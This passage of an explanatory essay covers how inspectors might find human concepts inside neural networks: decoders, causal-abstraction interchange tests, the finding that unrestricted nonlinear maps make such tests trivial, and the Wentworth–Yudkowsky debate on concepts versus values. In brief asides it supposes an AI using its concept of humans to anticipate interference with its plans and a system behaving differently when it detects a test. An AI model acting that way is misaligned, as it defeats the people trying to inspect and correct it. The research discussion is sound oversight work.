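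Chan and colleagues object that the practical hopes for natural abstractions depend on translation being fairly easy, and that information theory can't express this claim. Wentworth fully agreed, and said in 2023 that he had spent the past month mainly on how minds encode abstractions. Researchers have already developed a version of information theory that accounts for limits on computation. Chan and colleagues think the existing results might carry over to such a theory or need important changes.

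An inspector can restrict herself to simple decoders, such as weighted sums of activations. This excludes encrypted concepts. There is also some reason to expect a network to keep information in a usable form, because its later layers have to use it with limited computation. But those layers could use a form that the inspector's decoder can't read. If she uses a more powerful decoder and the activations still contain the whole photograph, the decoder may learn to recognise dogs by itself, even if the network has no concept of a dog.

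The length of the translation therefore matters, as well as whether one exists. In the discussion of his essay, Wentworth described a system that models the whole world as quantum fields. It can predict people, so their concepts are in its model in some sense, but it never reasons with those concepts. To give it the goal of helping dogs, someone would have to specify dogs in terms of quantum fields. In the worst case he considers, a faithful translation is too long to fit in the system.

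### Information that the model doesn't use

A concept that is easy to read from a model's internals may play no part in what the model does. A network that sorts dogs from cats might also carry information about whether each animal is indoors, because nothing removed it. To find out whether the network uses that information, researchers have to change that information inside the network and see whether the output changes.

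*Causal abstraction* defines a network as implementing an algorithm if the network's internal states can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that changing a variable has the same effect as changing the corresponding internal states.

One common test task is *hierarchical equality*. A network receives two pairs of objects and must answer "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. A natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. Suppose the network receives red, red, blue, blue in one run and red, green, blue, yellow in another. The correct answer is "yes" both times. Researchers take the part of the network's state that supposedly records whether the first pair matches, and copy it from the second run into the first. If the network implements the algorithm, its answer should change to "no", because its state now records a match only for the second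 pair. The fraction of such swaps that have the predicted effect is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

The relevant part of the state often isn't a single group of neurons, so researchers first transform the activations with an *alignment map*. They make the swap in the new coordinates and then reverse the transformation. Most studies use linear maps, which include rotations like the one that turned the positions of two particles into their sum and difference. But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity, and there is evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly.

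Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the test becomes trivial if the map is unrestricted. Under fairly weak assumptions, for any network and any algorithm, some map matches the two. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations, which means the activations still contain all the information in the input. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore compute whether the first pair matches even if the network never does. When researchers reverse the map, it can also supply activations that lead to the desired output, so in effect the map runs the algorithm.

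Sutter and colleagues confirmed this in experiments. Their nonlinear maps were over 80% accurate on untrained networks with random weights. They also tested language models on sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a coin to", where the next word should be "Anna". The maps reached 100% accuracy on untrained models, and also matched the algorithm to the smallest trained models, which can't do the task.

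Linear maps avoid this problem, but an inspector who allows nothing else may miss concepts that the network uses. Sutter and colleagues conclude that there is no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity. The difficulty resembles the ugly duckling theorem, because every algorithm fits the network unless someone favours some maps over others.

Interventions are still useful. Sutter and colleagues found that as training went on, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score, so the complexity of the required map is some evidence of what a network has learned. An inspector could run the same test on an untrained copy of the model and disregard any match she also finds there. She would still have to decide how complex a map to allow, which means assuming something about how models encode their concepts.

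### Concepts that shift during training

Soto worried that if a model acquired a goal about molecular patterns, its concepts might change after an inspector had approved them. He suggested checking the concepts repeatedly during training. This might take a trillion checks if concepts depended very strongly on goals, but his intuition was that the dependence wasn't that strong.

Wentworth gave the same answer as he did for games in which the agent receives its goal late. He expects the kind of AI that worries him to already track the most widely relevant abstractions, probably including most general properties of humans. So even if its goal shifted to molecular patterns, its human-like concepts should still be there for an inspector to find.

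That is a good reason to expect the concepts to survive, but a weaker reason to expect the system to keep using them in the same way. A system can have an accurate concept of "human" and use it only to predict who might interfere with its plans. An inspector could find the concept every month without noticing that its role had changed, so they would have to repeat the interventions as well.

### Shared concepts and shared values

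Agreement about concepts doesn't imply agreement about goals. Two chess players have the same concepts of check and checkmate, but each wants to checkmate the other. People sometimes overlook this when they cite Wentworth's estimates. He once gave about a 70% chance that the natural abstraction hypothesis is true and that the *inputs* to human values are natural abstractions, and later raised it to at least 85%. The inputs are the things people care about, such as friends, trees and perhaps liberty. Wentworth is less certain that human values themselves are a natural abstraction, mainly because they differ so much between cultures. People who agree about what liberty is may still disagree about how much safety to give up for it.

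*Why Care About Natural Latents?* explains that people cared about their friends long before anyone knew about quantum fields, so an AI system that is supposed to respect their values has to represent friends in some way. It must also connect its own goals to that representation, because a system could record what people mean by "friend" without caring about friends.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that even the concepts will match where it matters most. Wentworth's essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* quotes his claim that an AI "does not think like you do" and doesn't build its thoughts from human concepts. In a comment on the essay, Yudkowsky says he wouldn't be surprised to find a distinct concept of the electron in an AI system, because both people and machines have to predict a world that contains electrons. He expects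 less overlap for concepts about possible actions, and least for *reflective* concepts, such as "easy to understand", whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. A machine that doesn't experience effort might have no such concept, or might instead have seven categories for how well different methods work on a problem.

Yudkowsky thinks human values and *corrigibility* (accepting correction from people) are both heavily reflective. If he is right, an inspector who finds the concepts "apple" and "electron" in a model could conclude too quickly that it also contains "harm".

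Wentworth replied about a year and a half later that a machine which has to predict people might well need the concept "easy for a human to understand", though he wasn't confident. He agreed that the machine wouldn't use the concept for its own thinking in the way people do. Another commenter argued similarly that, because much of what happens on Earth depends on what people want, an efficient model of the world should represent human values fairly explicitly. On this view, an inspector could find human values in a model as facts about people, but would have no reason to expect the model to share them.

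Another commenter thinks that the natural abstraction hypothesis is false but that powerful AI systems will still understand people well. He argues that predictions made with human concepts are wrong at a certain rate, and that a system that needs to make far fewer mistakes will have to use different concepts. Such a system could still represent human concepts as a flawed theory that people hold, much as a physicist can explain an outdated theory of heat.

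Wentworth gives Yudkowsky's view about a 10 to 20% chance of being basically correct, and thinks a 99% chance of catastrophe would be a reasonable estimate if it is. In that case, researchers couldn't give a system any goal in human terms, and their methods for reading its concepts would yield only rough correlations that fail in new situations. If natural abstraction basically works, he thinks these methods could work. Yudkowsky suspects that more of their disagreement is about whether current training methods can reliably give a system any intended goal, even when its concepts would allow one. Wentworth doesn't expect them to either, and suggests his plan to redirect the search process as one possible alternative.

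### Agreement on a stated range of questions

Someone who thinks that every abstraction serves a purpose would first say which questions the concept of a dog is meant to answer. She would then check whether a person and a model agree on those questions, rather than whether the model has "the" concept of a dog. *Model Alignment Search* similarly holds that whether two neural systems are the same depends on one's goal.

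The model that also tracks whether an animal is indoors could pass a test on choosing pet food, because its concept and the person's give the same answer to every relevant question. If the person then asks the model to decide which animals to let into the house, the extra distinction could change its decisions, and she would have to test it again.

If a model agrees with people on all 3,000 questions drawn at random from the stated range, an inspector can be 95% confident that it disagrees on fewer than one in a thousand questions from that range. She doesn't need a theory of natural abstractions or access to the model's activations. But the figure doesn't apply to questions outside the range, or to a system that behaves differently when it detects a test. It is also an average over the whole range, so she would need many more tests of any rare situation in which a mistake would be especially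 harmful.

The intermediate view could combine the two approaches. According to the theory of condensation, if a person and a model answer the same list of questions and both store the answers efficiently enough, they must share the notes that serve the widest range of questions. An inspector could draw up the list and look for those notes in the model first, since a mismatch there would affect the most answers. The list would have to cover the situations the model will face, so the inspector would need to extend it and repeat the check whenever someone puts the model to a new use.
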